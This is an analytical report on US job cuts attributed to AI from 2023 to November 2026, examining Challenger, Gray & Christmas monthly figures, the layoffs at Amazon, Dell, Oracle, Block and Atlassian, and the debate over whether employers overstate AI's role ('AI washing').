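
The 2023 wave of job cuts followed a hiring boom during the pandemic, when people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online and technology companies hired quickly to keep up. When growth slowed, many of these companies had more staff than they needed. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CFO Dive (2026) that over-hiring was common among big technology firms between 2020 and 2023.

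At the same time, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to almost 5% a year later. That made borrowing more expensive and investors less patient with companies that were growing without earning much. In April 2023, Andy Challenger expected large layoffs to continue because of further rate increases and employers' efforts to control costs. Across all industries, employers gave market and economic conditions as the reason for 62% of that quarter's cuts.

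The technology sector cut far more jobs in the first quarter of 2023 than in the first quarter of 2026. Pandemic hiring and higher interest rates were enough to explain the 2023 cuts, which came before Challenger began counting AI-attributed cuts in May of that year. A high number of technology cuts is therefore weak evidence of AI's effects by itself.

### A few large employers

The monthly totals for technology swing widely, but most of the movement comes from one company each month.

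| Month in 2026 | Technology cuts | Largest known announcement | All other technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | Amazon, 16,000 | 6,291 |
| February | 11,039 | Block, about 4,000 | about 7,000 |
| March | 18,720 | Dell, about 11,000 | about 7,700 |
| First quarter | 52,050 | about 31,000 | about 21,000 |

Amazon, Dell and the digital payments company Block account for about 60% of the quarter's technology cuts, and Amazon alone for 31%. Cuts at all other technology companies rose by only about 700 a month. The Dell figure is based on the assumption that Challenger counted the whole fall in the company's headcount. Challenger almost certainly counted Block's cuts under technology, because the separate fintech category had only 110 cuts in February.

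The table counts Amazon as a technology company, although it is also a retailer and runs a huge network of warehouses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) attributes most of that month's technology cuts to Amazon. Amazon's 16,000 cuts also could not have been counted under retail or warehousing, because retailers announced only 3,193 cuts in January and warehousing companies 2,339.

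The same classification probably explains why Challenger recorded 258,599 technology hiring plans for 2025. Amazon hires a very large number of seasonal warehouse workers each autumn, and few of them do what is usually considered technology work. By contrast, Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026) describes the January cuts as corporate positions.

Amazon announced the cuts on 28 January and attributed them to an ongoing reorganization. CFO Dive noted that the company did not mention AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would lead to job losses in the coming years, but Andy Challenger thought this cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology".

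Challenger cannot have filed all of Amazon's cuts under AI, because employers in all industries cited AI for only 7,624 cuts that month. It most likely filed them under restructuring, which had 20,044. If it had filed them all under AI, the AI total for the quarter would have been 43,645, in second place just behind market and economic conditions.

Challenger's decision on Amazon is hard to reconcile with how it probably classified Dell's cuts two months later. Neither company named AI as the reason for its smaller workforce, but Challenger apparently accepted Amazon's explanation and attributed Dell's cuts to AI.

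### Oracle and Meta

The March report also named Oracle and Meta, without saying how many jobs either had cut.

On 31 March, the last day of the quarter, Oracle laid off employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries. They received emails at about 6 a.m. telling them that it was their last working day, according to The Next Web (2026). The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the company would cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, but Oracle gave no number.

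The first official figure came in June, when Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) listed about 141,000 employees at the end of May, 21,000 fewer than a year earlier. Like Dell's figure, this is a net fall over twelve months, so it includes people who left by choice and people Oracle laid off before March. But layoffs must have been a large part of it. Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026) reports that severance and other exit costs rose to $1.84 billion that year, from $374 million the year before.

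Oracle gave staff and investors different explanations. FOX 35 Orlando's *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* quotes the email to staff, which referred to "a broader organizational change". Three weeks earlier, in a press release about its results, Oracle had told investors that AI tools for writing code let it build more software "in less time with fewer people". The reasons for the restructuring given in the June filing include changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, and acquisitions. The filing adds that the use of AI across the company has also reduced the workforce. Oracle, unlike Dell, therefore attributed some job losses to AI, but it never said how many.

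The filing does show where the jobs disappeared. The earlier figures in this comparison come from Oracle (2025).

| Part of Oracle | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −14% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −8% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −19% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −8% |
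| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −33% |
| Whole company | 162,000 | 141,000 | −13% |

Research and development shrank at about the same rate as the company as a whole, and sales and marketing shrank faster. If coding tools had been the main cause, research and development should have shrunk much faster than the rest of the company. This test is rough, because the numbers are rounded and AI may have taken over some sales work too. Still, only a third of the net reduction was in research and development, so AI that writes code probably explains less than half of the total.

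Only about 9,000 of the 21,000 jobs in Oracle's worldwide reduction were in the United States. If Challenger counted the whole reduction, as it apparently did with Dell, more than half of the Oracle jobs in its count of cuts by "U.S.-based employers" were abroad. Challenger had warned in the March report that more technology layoffs were likely. HR Dive (2026) reported 33,361 technology job cuts for April, nearly two-thirds of the sector's first-quarter total. It is unclear how many, if any, were at Oracle.

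Meta's cuts were much smaller. Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) reported on 13 January that the company was cutting more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, its virtual reality and wearable devices division. That was roughly 10% of the division's staff and about 2% of the quarter's technology cuts.

Meta had already told Fortune (2025) that it was moving some of its investment from the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, to AI glasses and other wearables. In KTVU's *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the layoffs were part of that shift and that the savings would go to wearables. By this account, Meta dropped one set of products for another that happens to use AI, and nobody at the company suggested that AI had taken over the laid-off workers' jobs.

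Challenger wrote in April that the Reality Labs layoffs were still under way, so it may have meant a later round. FOX 35 Orlando's story on Oracle included a headline about roughly 700 cuts across several Meta teams.

### Technology cuts and AI-attributed cuts

The technology total includes cuts made for any reason, and the AI total includes cuts by employers in any industry. Some cuts appear in both totals, but many appear in only one.

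Employers in all industries cited AI for 27,645 job cuts in the first quarter. Even if all of those cuts had been at technology companies, employers would have given other reasons for 24,405 technology cuts, or 47% of the sector's total.

The true number is probably higher, because some of the AI-attributed cuts seem to have been in the chemical industry. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts in January, mostly at Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. Challenger recorded no cuts under its separate automation label that month, so it probably counted Dow's under AI. In that case, Dow may have accounted for more than half of January's AI-attributed cuts.

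These clues suggest that AI was the stated reason for roughly 29% to 44% of the sector's cuts. The lower figure uses about 15,000 AI-attributed technology cuts, since Dell and Block, which did cite AI, would together bring the total to that number. The upper figure uses about 23,000, the most that technology companies could have had if all 4,701 of January's chemical cuts were attributed to AI. Across this range, technology companies would have made more than half of the AI-attributed cuts, but most technology cuts would have had some other stated reason.

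Some press accounts blurred this distinction. The Supply & Demand Chain Executive headline *AI Causes Mass Layoffs in Technology, Transportation Markets* (2026) is wrong about transportation and overstated for technology. Almost all of the quarter's transportation cuts came from UPS, which announced 30,000 in January after ending its business with Amazon. Challenger attributed 30,784 cuts that month to contract loss, so it clearly did not attribute UPS's cuts to AI.

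Bloomberg was more careful in *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026), reporting the technology total separately from AI's share of cuts in all industries. But the article's opening sentence linked the growing technology layoffs to investment in AI, so a reader could easily conclude that AI explained all 52,050 technology cuts.

### The pressures on technology companies

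In the February report, Andy Challenger gave several reasons for the sector's cuts. He called AI "the big story" but also named concerns about regulation around the world, the higher costs of employing people and obtaining funding, and a slowdown in digital advertising, which he blamed on tariffs and economic uncertainty. A month later, he mentioned only AI when discussing technology companies, saying it was replacing some coding work and taking up money that would otherwise have paid for staff.

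Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not estimate how many cuts each pressure caused, and its table of employers' stated reasons gives little indication. Employers in all industries attributed only 148 cuts in the quarter to government regulations and 294 to tariffs. These low counts do not rule out either pressure as a cause, because a company that loses advertising revenue to tariffs would more naturally cite market conditions.

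The explanations also apply to different companies. Weaker advertising could matter a lot to Meta, which earns most of its money from ads, but hardly at all to Dell. Labor costs are a plausible factor at Oracle, which says in its filing that it manages expenses by hiring in countries where skilled staff cost less. Its American workforce shrank by about 16% over the year, while its workforce abroad shrank by 12%.

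Funding costs are hard to separate from AI as a reason for job cuts. In 2023, higher interest rates put pressure on companies that had hired too many people. By 2026, many technology companies also needed money for AI, and cutting staff was one way to get it. The software company Atlassian announced 1,600 job cuts in March and said the savings would pay for more spending on AI (The Irish Times, 2026).

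## The AI count month by month, 2023 to November 2026

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts every month from March through July 2026. In October, employers cited AI for only 1,265 cuts, less than a tenth of the March number, but the count jumped to 20,992 in November. The yearly totals, by contrast, have risen every year since Challenger began counting AI-attributed cuts in May 2023.

| Period | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Share without government |
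|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (AI from May) | 721,677 | about 4,250 | 0.6% | — |
| 2024 | 761,358 | about 12,700 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% | 21.3% |

The running total in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) implies 16,989 AI-attributed cuts for 2023 and 2024 together. The split between the two years is approximate, but it fits Constantz's figure of more than 4,600 cuts between May 2023 and early 2024.

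### The monthly series

Most of the monthly counts come from Challenger's own reports. The October and November 2026 counts come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which summarizes the firm's November report. The September 2026 count is the 2026 total through November minus the counts for the other ten months.

The figures for early 2025 are less exact. Andy Challenger told Fortune (2025) that employers had cited AI for over 10,000 cuts in July. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Pharma and Finance Lead as August 2025 Job Cuts Rise 39%* (2025) gives 10,375 for the first eight months, which leaves fewer than 375 for the other seven months combined.

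| Month | All cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share | Technology cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June and August 2025 | 830,287 | under 375 (derived) | under 0.1% | 89,202 |
| July 2025 | 62,075 | over 10,000 | 16–17% | 13,037 |
| September 2025 | 54,064 | 7,000 | 13% | 5,639 |
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% | 33,281 |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% | 12,377 |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% | 909 |
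| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February 2026 | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April 2026 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August 2026 | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September 2026 | 43,281 | 3,961 (derived) | 9% | 10,799 |
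| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 (derived) |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |

Employers cited AI for twice as many cuts in October 2025 as in March 2026, and that October accounted for 57% of the 2025 AI total. The highest monthly total since then is 38,579 cuts, in May 2026.

But March was very likely the first month AI led the stated reasons for job cuts. Cost-cutting was well ahead in October 2025, with 50,437 cuts, and restructuring led in November, with 20,217, according to Blumenfeld. For September, the running totals in the August report and in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) imply 13,622 cuts from closings, almost twice as many as from AI. In 2023 and 2024, employers attributed an average of only about 850 cuts a month to AI.

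July 2025 is the only month for which there is real doubt about whether AI was the leading reason. AI's share that month was about a sixth, which would be low for a leading reason. In 2026, the leading reason has had a share of at least 22% in every month whose ranking is known.

AI's lead in March also depended on how Challenger classified Dell's job cuts. If Challenger had listed them under another reason, AI's run as the top reason would have started in April.

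### Whether March began a trend

AI now appears regularly in the table. In October 2026, its lowest month of the year, employers cited it for more than twice as many cuts as in the eight lowest months of 2025 combined.

But from July to November 2026, employers attributed 40,650 cuts to AI, about a quarter fewer than the roughly 54,000 in the same months of 2025. All of the year's increase came in the first half, when employers attributed 101,743 cuts to AI, compared with fewer than 375 a year earlier.

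Part of that contrast comes from the "possibly AI" category, which included 20,219 cuts in 2025, all by the end of August. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) says the category applies when a company gives new technology as the main reason for its layoffs and alludes to AI without directly tying AI to the cuts.

The same report gives the example of Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system that eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, the hospital's leaders called that misleading, and Challenger put the 12 jobs under "possibly AI". They were the only cuts in that category in the first eight months of 2026.

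Either companies have become much more explicit about AI, or Challenger now puts fewer doubtful cases in a separate category. Dell's annual report did not name any new technology as the main reason for its smaller workforce, so it would not seem to qualify even for the "possibly AI" category under the July rule.

Job cuts explicitly attributed to AI rose 160% from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. Including the "possibly AI" and automation categories lowers the increase to about 92%, assuming that Challenger added nothing to those two categories after August.

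### How the total affects AI's share

AI's 4.5% share of 2025 job cuts is low partly because of the federal cuts. Excluding that year's 308,167 government cuts raises the share to 6.1%, and excluding only the 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to DOGE raises it to 6.0%.

So the federal cuts explain very little of the jump in AI's share to 21% in 2026, much less than the fall in non-AI cuts outside government. Those cuts fell 35%, from about 808,000 in the first eleven months of 2025 to about 526,000 in the same months of 2026, assuming government employers attributed no cuts to AI. If those cuts had stayed level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 15%. A little over half of the increase in the share therefore came from more AI-attributed cuts, and the rest from fewer cuts for other reasons.

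Retailers and warehousing companies each announced 77% fewer cuts than in 2025, and together they account for about half of the fall. Some of the remainder could be relabeling, if employers now cite AI for cuts they would once have called restructuring. Relabeling from restructuring to AI appears to have been limited, because restructuring cuts fell by 23,222 in the first eight months of the year compared with 2025, while AI-attributed cuts rose by 105,800. This evidence is weak, because restructuring cuts might otherwise have increased, and employers could also have switched to AI from vaguer reasons such as market conditions, which accounted for 93,962 fewer cuts.

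AI's monthly share also depends on the total number of cuts. AI-attributed cuts fell by more than a fifth from June to July, but AI's share rose from 31% to 33% because July's total for all reasons was the lowest in two years. The share rose from 7% in January to 10% in February because January's total included 30,000 cuts at UPS. Without them, January's share would also have been 10%.

### The employers behind the peaks

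Amazon was probably the main source of the October 2025 peak. Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reports that Amazon laid off 14,000 corporate workers that month and that Meta cut over 600 jobs, some in its AI division. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also names UPS and Target among the employers in the October count.

UPS was not the source of the AI total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 47,878 cuts in warehousing that month and 46,710 in Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters. If most of these were at UPS and had a single stated reason, that reason must have been cost-cutting, the only category large enough to include them.

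Washington State, where Amazon is based, had 40,108 cuts in October, compared with about 4,200 a month from January to September. This suggests that Challenger recorded a large number of cuts for Amazon. A figure of 14,000 would leave most of the increase unexplained, so Challenger may have used a higher one. Challenger attributed 21,104 cuts to market and economic conditions. If its Amazon figure was higher than that, cost-cutting and AI were the only categories large enough to include it.

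In that case, Challenger attributed Amazon's October layoffs to AI but not the 16,000 Amazon announced in January. Amazon may have explained the two rounds differently. Either way, changing how one company's layoffs were classified would have tripled January's AI total or removed most of the October peak.

Oracle is the most obvious candidate to explain the April 2026 count. Its layoffs began on the last day of March, apparently too late for that month's count, and it had told investors that AI tools let it build software with fewer people. Oracle is based in Austin, and Challenger's state totals imply 20,666 Texas cuts in January and April combined. That offers some support, but the totals don't show how many of those cuts came in April.

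Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April. CBS News (2026) reported that some of them were moving money from labor to AI. Andy Challenger said that month that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going. The April peak may therefore include many cuts that employers made to pay for AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) does not name the employers behind the record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI, but they were probably technology companies based in California. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, and financial technology companies announced another 5,731, most of them attributed to AI. California had 35,101 cuts, more than three times its monthly average from January to April.

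AI was still the leading stated reason for job cuts in June and July. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) recorded 14,029 cuts attributed to AI in June. The July total included cuts at the payments company Visa, which announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. Challenger called this a straightforward case, but a company can expect AI to reshape its work without having software ready to do the jobs it is cutting.

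### The quiet months

AI dropped to fourth among the stated reasons for job cuts in August, behind restructuring, market conditions and closings. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), Andy Challenger called it the quietest August since 2022, though close to the average since the mid-2010s. By early November he was describing "a low-fire environment", in a comment published in Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026). He said employers were holding on to their workers as the holidays approached.

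That may explain why employers announced few job cuts, but not why they cited AI less. Total cuts rose 58% from July to August, while AI-attributed cuts fell 68%. The largest August announcements came from other kinds of company. Consumer products companies announced 10,057 cuts, driven by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics maker Estée Lauder, and the meat producer Tyson cut jobs because of a cattle shortage.

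A lull in technology layoffs also explains only part of the fall in the AI count. Technology companies announced more cuts in September than in July, but the AI count for all industries was about a third of July's. At least 63% of September's technology cuts must have had a stated reason other than AI.

The drop probably occurred because the count depends on a few big announcements, and none of them cited AI in those three months. In July, before the drop, Andy Challenger had predicted that companies would word their announcements more carefully as regulations took shape. The timing fits his prediction, but the rebound in November makes it hard to believe that large employers had become unwilling to mention AI.

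### November and the year so far

"AI was back in a big way in November," Andy Challenger said, and this time the employers citing it included consumer goods makers and insurers. The totals confirm that the mix of industries had changed. Even if every technology cut that month cited AI, other industries accounted for at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds. The same calculation for May gives a minimum of 337.

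Procter & Gamble was probably the largest of these employers. It plans to reduce its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and Human Resources Director reports that it gave AI as one of the reasons. For November, Blumenfeld reports 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, and 16,807 in consumer products, the sector's highest since at least 2012. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

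Technology and insurance together had 12,660 cuts, so at least 8,332 AI-attributed cuts must have come from other industries. Consumer products is the most likely source, which suggests that Challenger attributed much or all of Procter & Gamble's planned cuts to AI. If so, Procter & Gamble may have accounted for most of the month's AI total, as Dell probably did in March.

The two entries would describe very different events, however, because Dell's workforce had already shrunk by the time Challenger counted the reduction, while Procter & Gamble has about four years to carry out its plan. Challenger notes in its recent reports that it records the announced figure when a plan gives a range or is spread over several years, but it does not specify which end of a range it uses. Procter & Gamble's entry would be 50% larger at the upper end of its range than at the lower end.

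Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the year's 692,510 job cuts through November 2026, or about 21%. The AI total since 2023 was 214,218, which does not include the double count that inflated the figure published in March.

As of August, AI was still the year's leading stated reason for job cuts, 10,840 cuts ahead of market and economic conditions. It has probably lost that position since, because market conditions led in September, October and November, with 25,107 cuts in November alone. Only about 12,000 more cuts in September and October combined, or 14% of all the cuts announced in those two months, would have been enough to put market conditions ahead of AI for the year.

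## What employers mean when they cite AI

The AI totals combine job cuts made for different reasons. Sometimes software has taken over the work. Sometimes the employer wants to spend the savings on AI, or expects AI to do the work later. An employer may also cut jobs for another reason and attribute the cuts to AI, which critics call AI washing.

| How AI becomes the stated reason | What happens | What would show it |
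|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The employer puts software to work, finds that it handles much of a job, and dismisses people it no longer needs | The same work gets done as well as before, without rehiring or outsourcing |
| Budget shift | The employer wants to spend more on AI and cuts its payroll to find the money | Spending on AI rises by about as much as payroll falls |
| Expectation | Managers predict what AI will soon be able to do and cut staff in advance | The software takes over the work later, or the employer has to rehire |
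| AI washing | The employer decides on cuts for another reason and then chooses AI as the explanation | The plans came before the AI explanation, or nobody used AI in the affected jobs |

One round of layoffs can involve several of these, and companies rarely publish enough to tell them apart.

### Software that already does the work

Salesforce, which sells sales and customer service software, cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. According to HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company now used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and added, "I need less heads". The Irish Times dates the cuts to September 2025, when Challenger attributed 7,000 job cuts to AI, so Salesforce may account for more than half of that month's total.

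Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks AI can be a convenient excuse for ordinary cuts, but he told The Guardian that Salesforce's explanation was plausible because customer support is close to what current systems can do. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, sees more boards ordering managers to automate customer service, which employs a lot of people and which companies tend to regard as a cost.

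Figures from Atlassian also suggest that AI can do much of this work. In an April 2026 letter to shareholders, the company reported that AI resolved more than 70% of over 100,000 conversations in its own support operations. Atlassian may still need more than 30% of its support staff, because people probably get the harder questions. If each of those takes three times as long as a question the software can answer, AI has taken over about 44% of the work.

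Both companies sell the kind of software they are praising, so they have a commercial reason to make it sound effective. Benioff's two headcounts don't show whether the 4,000 people left Salesforce or moved to other jobs there, or whether customers get answers as good as before. Still, Benioff described software already in use in a job it can plausibly do, which is better evidence of replacement than most announcements offer.

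### Payroll money moved to AI

In March 2026, Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Atlassian (2026) told staff in a memo that the cuts were meant to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen its finances. The chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, rejected the phrase "AI replaces people" as a description of the company's approach, but wrote that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI did not change the skills the company needed or the number of roles in some areas. The main reason was therefore a shift in the budget, though it is unknown how many of the jobs AI replaced.

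Investors had also put Atlassian under pressure. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports that the company's shares had lost more than half their value since January because traders feared that AI agents would make conventional business software obsolete. AI can lead to job losses even if it does none of a company's work and the company spends nothing extra on it, because managers cut costs to win back investors' confidence.

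Atlassian's later results at least partly fit a budget shift. *Atlassian defies the 'SaaSpocalypse' with a 39% surge* (Dina, 2026) reports that its April-to-June revenue rose 28% from a year earlier, to $1.77 billion, and that it went from a $28 million operating loss to a $211 million profit. Those figures imply that its costs rose by about $150 million, or roughly 10%, although it had cut a tenth of its staff. The company was therefore spending more on something other than the people it had laid off, but the totals do not show how much of that went to AI.

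The return to profit also means that Atlassian did not put all of its extra revenue into AI, which it had never promised to do. The memo also aimed for faster progress towards lasting profitability, and Atlassian's *TEAM Q4 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) repeated both aims in August. By November, the company was forecasting revenue growth of about 13.75% for the full financial year, well below the 24% it had just reported for the quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026). If growth slows that much, it will be harder to tell a budget shift from ordinary cost-cutting.

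The design software company Autodesk made a similar case in January, when it announced about 1,000 job cuts, mostly in sales, and said it was redirecting investment towards AI. Atlassian, by contrast, was cutting other staff partly to spend more on sales. Neither announcement depended on AI being able to sell software. Autodesk's explanation would be easier to check if it published its AI spending before and after the cuts and how much pay it saved.

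### Cuts made ahead of the software

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advises reading past the headlines about AI layoffs. He said in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that many companies actually write something like "We expect that AI will cover this work." He thinks they have not yet gotten AI to do the work and are only hoping to.

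In November 2025, for example, Enrique Lores, chief executive of the computer maker HP, told investors that AI would improve productivity and customer satisfaction, and that this could allow HP to cut 6,000 jobs over the following years. HP was describing savings it hoped to make, which is not evidence that software was doing the work of 6,000 people.

J. P. Gownder of Forrester thinks many of these plans will disappoint. He told The Guardian that some chief executives with little detailed knowledge of AI were laying off 20% to 30% of their employees and planning to use AI to fill the gaps. Without software ready for the job, he said, replacing a person with AI could take 18 to 24 months, "if it even works".

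Some announcements mention AI without making a definite prediction. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, Beth Galetti, a senior vice-president, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that Amazon needed "to be organized more leanly". She connected AI with a smaller workforce but did not claim that it had taken over those 14,000 jobs. Her memo may explain why Challenger apparently attributed Amazon's October cuts to AI but not the 16,000 that followed in January.

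Only time can show whether an expectation was right, and by then Challenger has already counted the cuts.

### Block's 4,000 job cuts

Block's layoffs show how hard it can be to separate expectation from AI washing, even with nine months of later evidence. On 26 February 2026, the company said it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the cuts directly to efficiency gains from AI. According to DL News (2026), the company had never before cited AI for layoffs. Block probably accounts for about 85% of the 4,680 job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI that month.

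Dorsey claimed that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, gave details in an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. Ahuja reported a 40% gain per engineer since September from AI tools, and said that a risk model that once took a quarter to build now took a fraction of that time.

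Even taken at face value, the 40% gain would not explain cuts this large. If every engineer gets 40% more done, a company can produce the same amount with 29% fewer engineers. Block cut more than 40% of its whole workforce, including people who write no code, and it planned to keep growing. Ahuja also acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. Block's leaders considered a series of smaller cuts but preferred one large restructuring that suited the future they expected. Their decision seems to have been based more on what they thought AI would soon do than on what it already did.

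Block also had an older reason to cut jobs. In late 2023, when it employed 13,000 people, Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", Fortune (2024) reported. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Less than three weeks before the AI announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Block might cut up to 10% of its staff in a business overhaul. If the February cuts included those jobs, up to about a quarter of the cuts may have been planned before Block publicly connected them with AI.

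The announcement soon drew suspicion, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) indicates. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but said it had corrected the problem in mid-2024. Ahuja pointed to gross profit per employee, which had stayed at about $500,000 while the company hired quickly, then reached roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. She expected it to reach about $2 million in 2026.

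The figures up to 2025 are fair evidence against the charge that Block was simply bloated, since by this measure it was already twice as efficient as in 2019. But we can't infer anything about AI from the $2 million. Block expected gross profit to grow 18% in 2026, and with 40% fewer staff, that growth would roughly double gross profit per employee whatever the reason for the cuts.

So far, Block has not had to reverse its job cuts. By mid-March it had rehired about four people, one of whom said the company had blamed a clerical error for the layoff (Business Today, *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees*, 2026). In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block release products faster despite the cuts and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026).

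Block's results were also strong in the third quarter, when gross profit rose 22% and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits almost all of the rise in operating income to lending through Block's payment app, Cash App. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also cites Cash App, along with steady consumer spending. The layoffs probably contributed more than these articles suggest. Block projected that they would save $800 million to $900 million a year. If those savings had fully taken effect, one quarter's share would be about half of the increase in operating income.

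Block's spending on product development fell by 11%, and 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese business report, took the combination of lower spending and higher profit as a sign that AI and automation were making up for the reduction. But an overstaffed company could also cut jobs, keep growing and rehire very few of the people it let go. Block's results make it less likely that Dorsey cut people the company badly needed, but they cannot show whether AI or earlier over-hiring made those people dispensable.

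In November, Block cut more jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and learning and content. The only detailed account available is Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider. Dorsey had defended the size of the February cuts by arguing that repeated rounds would damage morale and trust. The November notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. The new cuts could be the expected replacement finally happening, or another round of cost-cutting. Dorsey's emphasis has also varied. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he attributed the 4,000 cuts to a chain of command that slowed information. This reason was not completely new, since he had already mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" alongside AI in February.

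### The case for AI washing

In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were presenting layoffs as good news to hide problems such as weak demand or past over-hiring. Citing AI lets a chief executive appear to be preparing for the future instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people.

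Oxford Economics also argued that "if AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating", because fewer people would be producing the same output. It found that growth had generally not accelerated and had recently slowed. It accepted that new technologies can take years to raise productivity, but concluded that companies were still mostly experimenting with AI.

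Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that the companies citing AI were automating much work. He thinks many of the announcements are meant to "impress" investors. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, called the number of AI-attributed cuts in 2025 "implausible", saying that workforces do not adjust to a new technology within three years. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 cuts that year, and Gimbel suggested that some avoided mentioning tariffs because they feared the political consequences.

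The case that employers overstate AI's role in job cuts is quite strong. Companies have a motive to cite AI, and their announcements often describe what they hope it will do rather than what it has done. Other likely causes seem to be missing from Challenger's count, and the national figures show no sign that AI is replacing workers on a mass scale.

The productivity test, however, cannot show that employers mislabeled the cuts Challenger counted. About 160 million people in the United States had jobs in March 2026. If AI had completely taken over the work of all 54,836 people whose jobs employers cut in 2025 while citing AI, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, far too little to notice in national statistics. Even the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2026 would have raised it by about 0.09%. The test is still good evidence against mass replacement, which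 is what Oxford Economics mainly used it for.

Gimbel's argument about timing is stronger for some jobs than for others. Most companies need years to reorganize around a new technology, but a programmer can start using a coding assistant right away. Customer support may also change quickly, because many companies already handle it through written messages.

Employers may also be trying to impress customers. Salesforce sells AI agents, and this autumn Block launched Builderlab, a platform that offers its internal AI tools to other companies. Saying that AI allowed it to cut thousands of jobs helps a company advertise the AI it sells. The claim may still be true, but this is a reason to want more evidence than the company's word.

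### Employers that avoid naming AI

Many employers have reasons to keep AI out of their announcements, such as avoiding the bad headlines that Andy Challenger mentioned in 2024. Estrada reported in March 2026 that some companies were still playing down the connection between AI and their job cuts.

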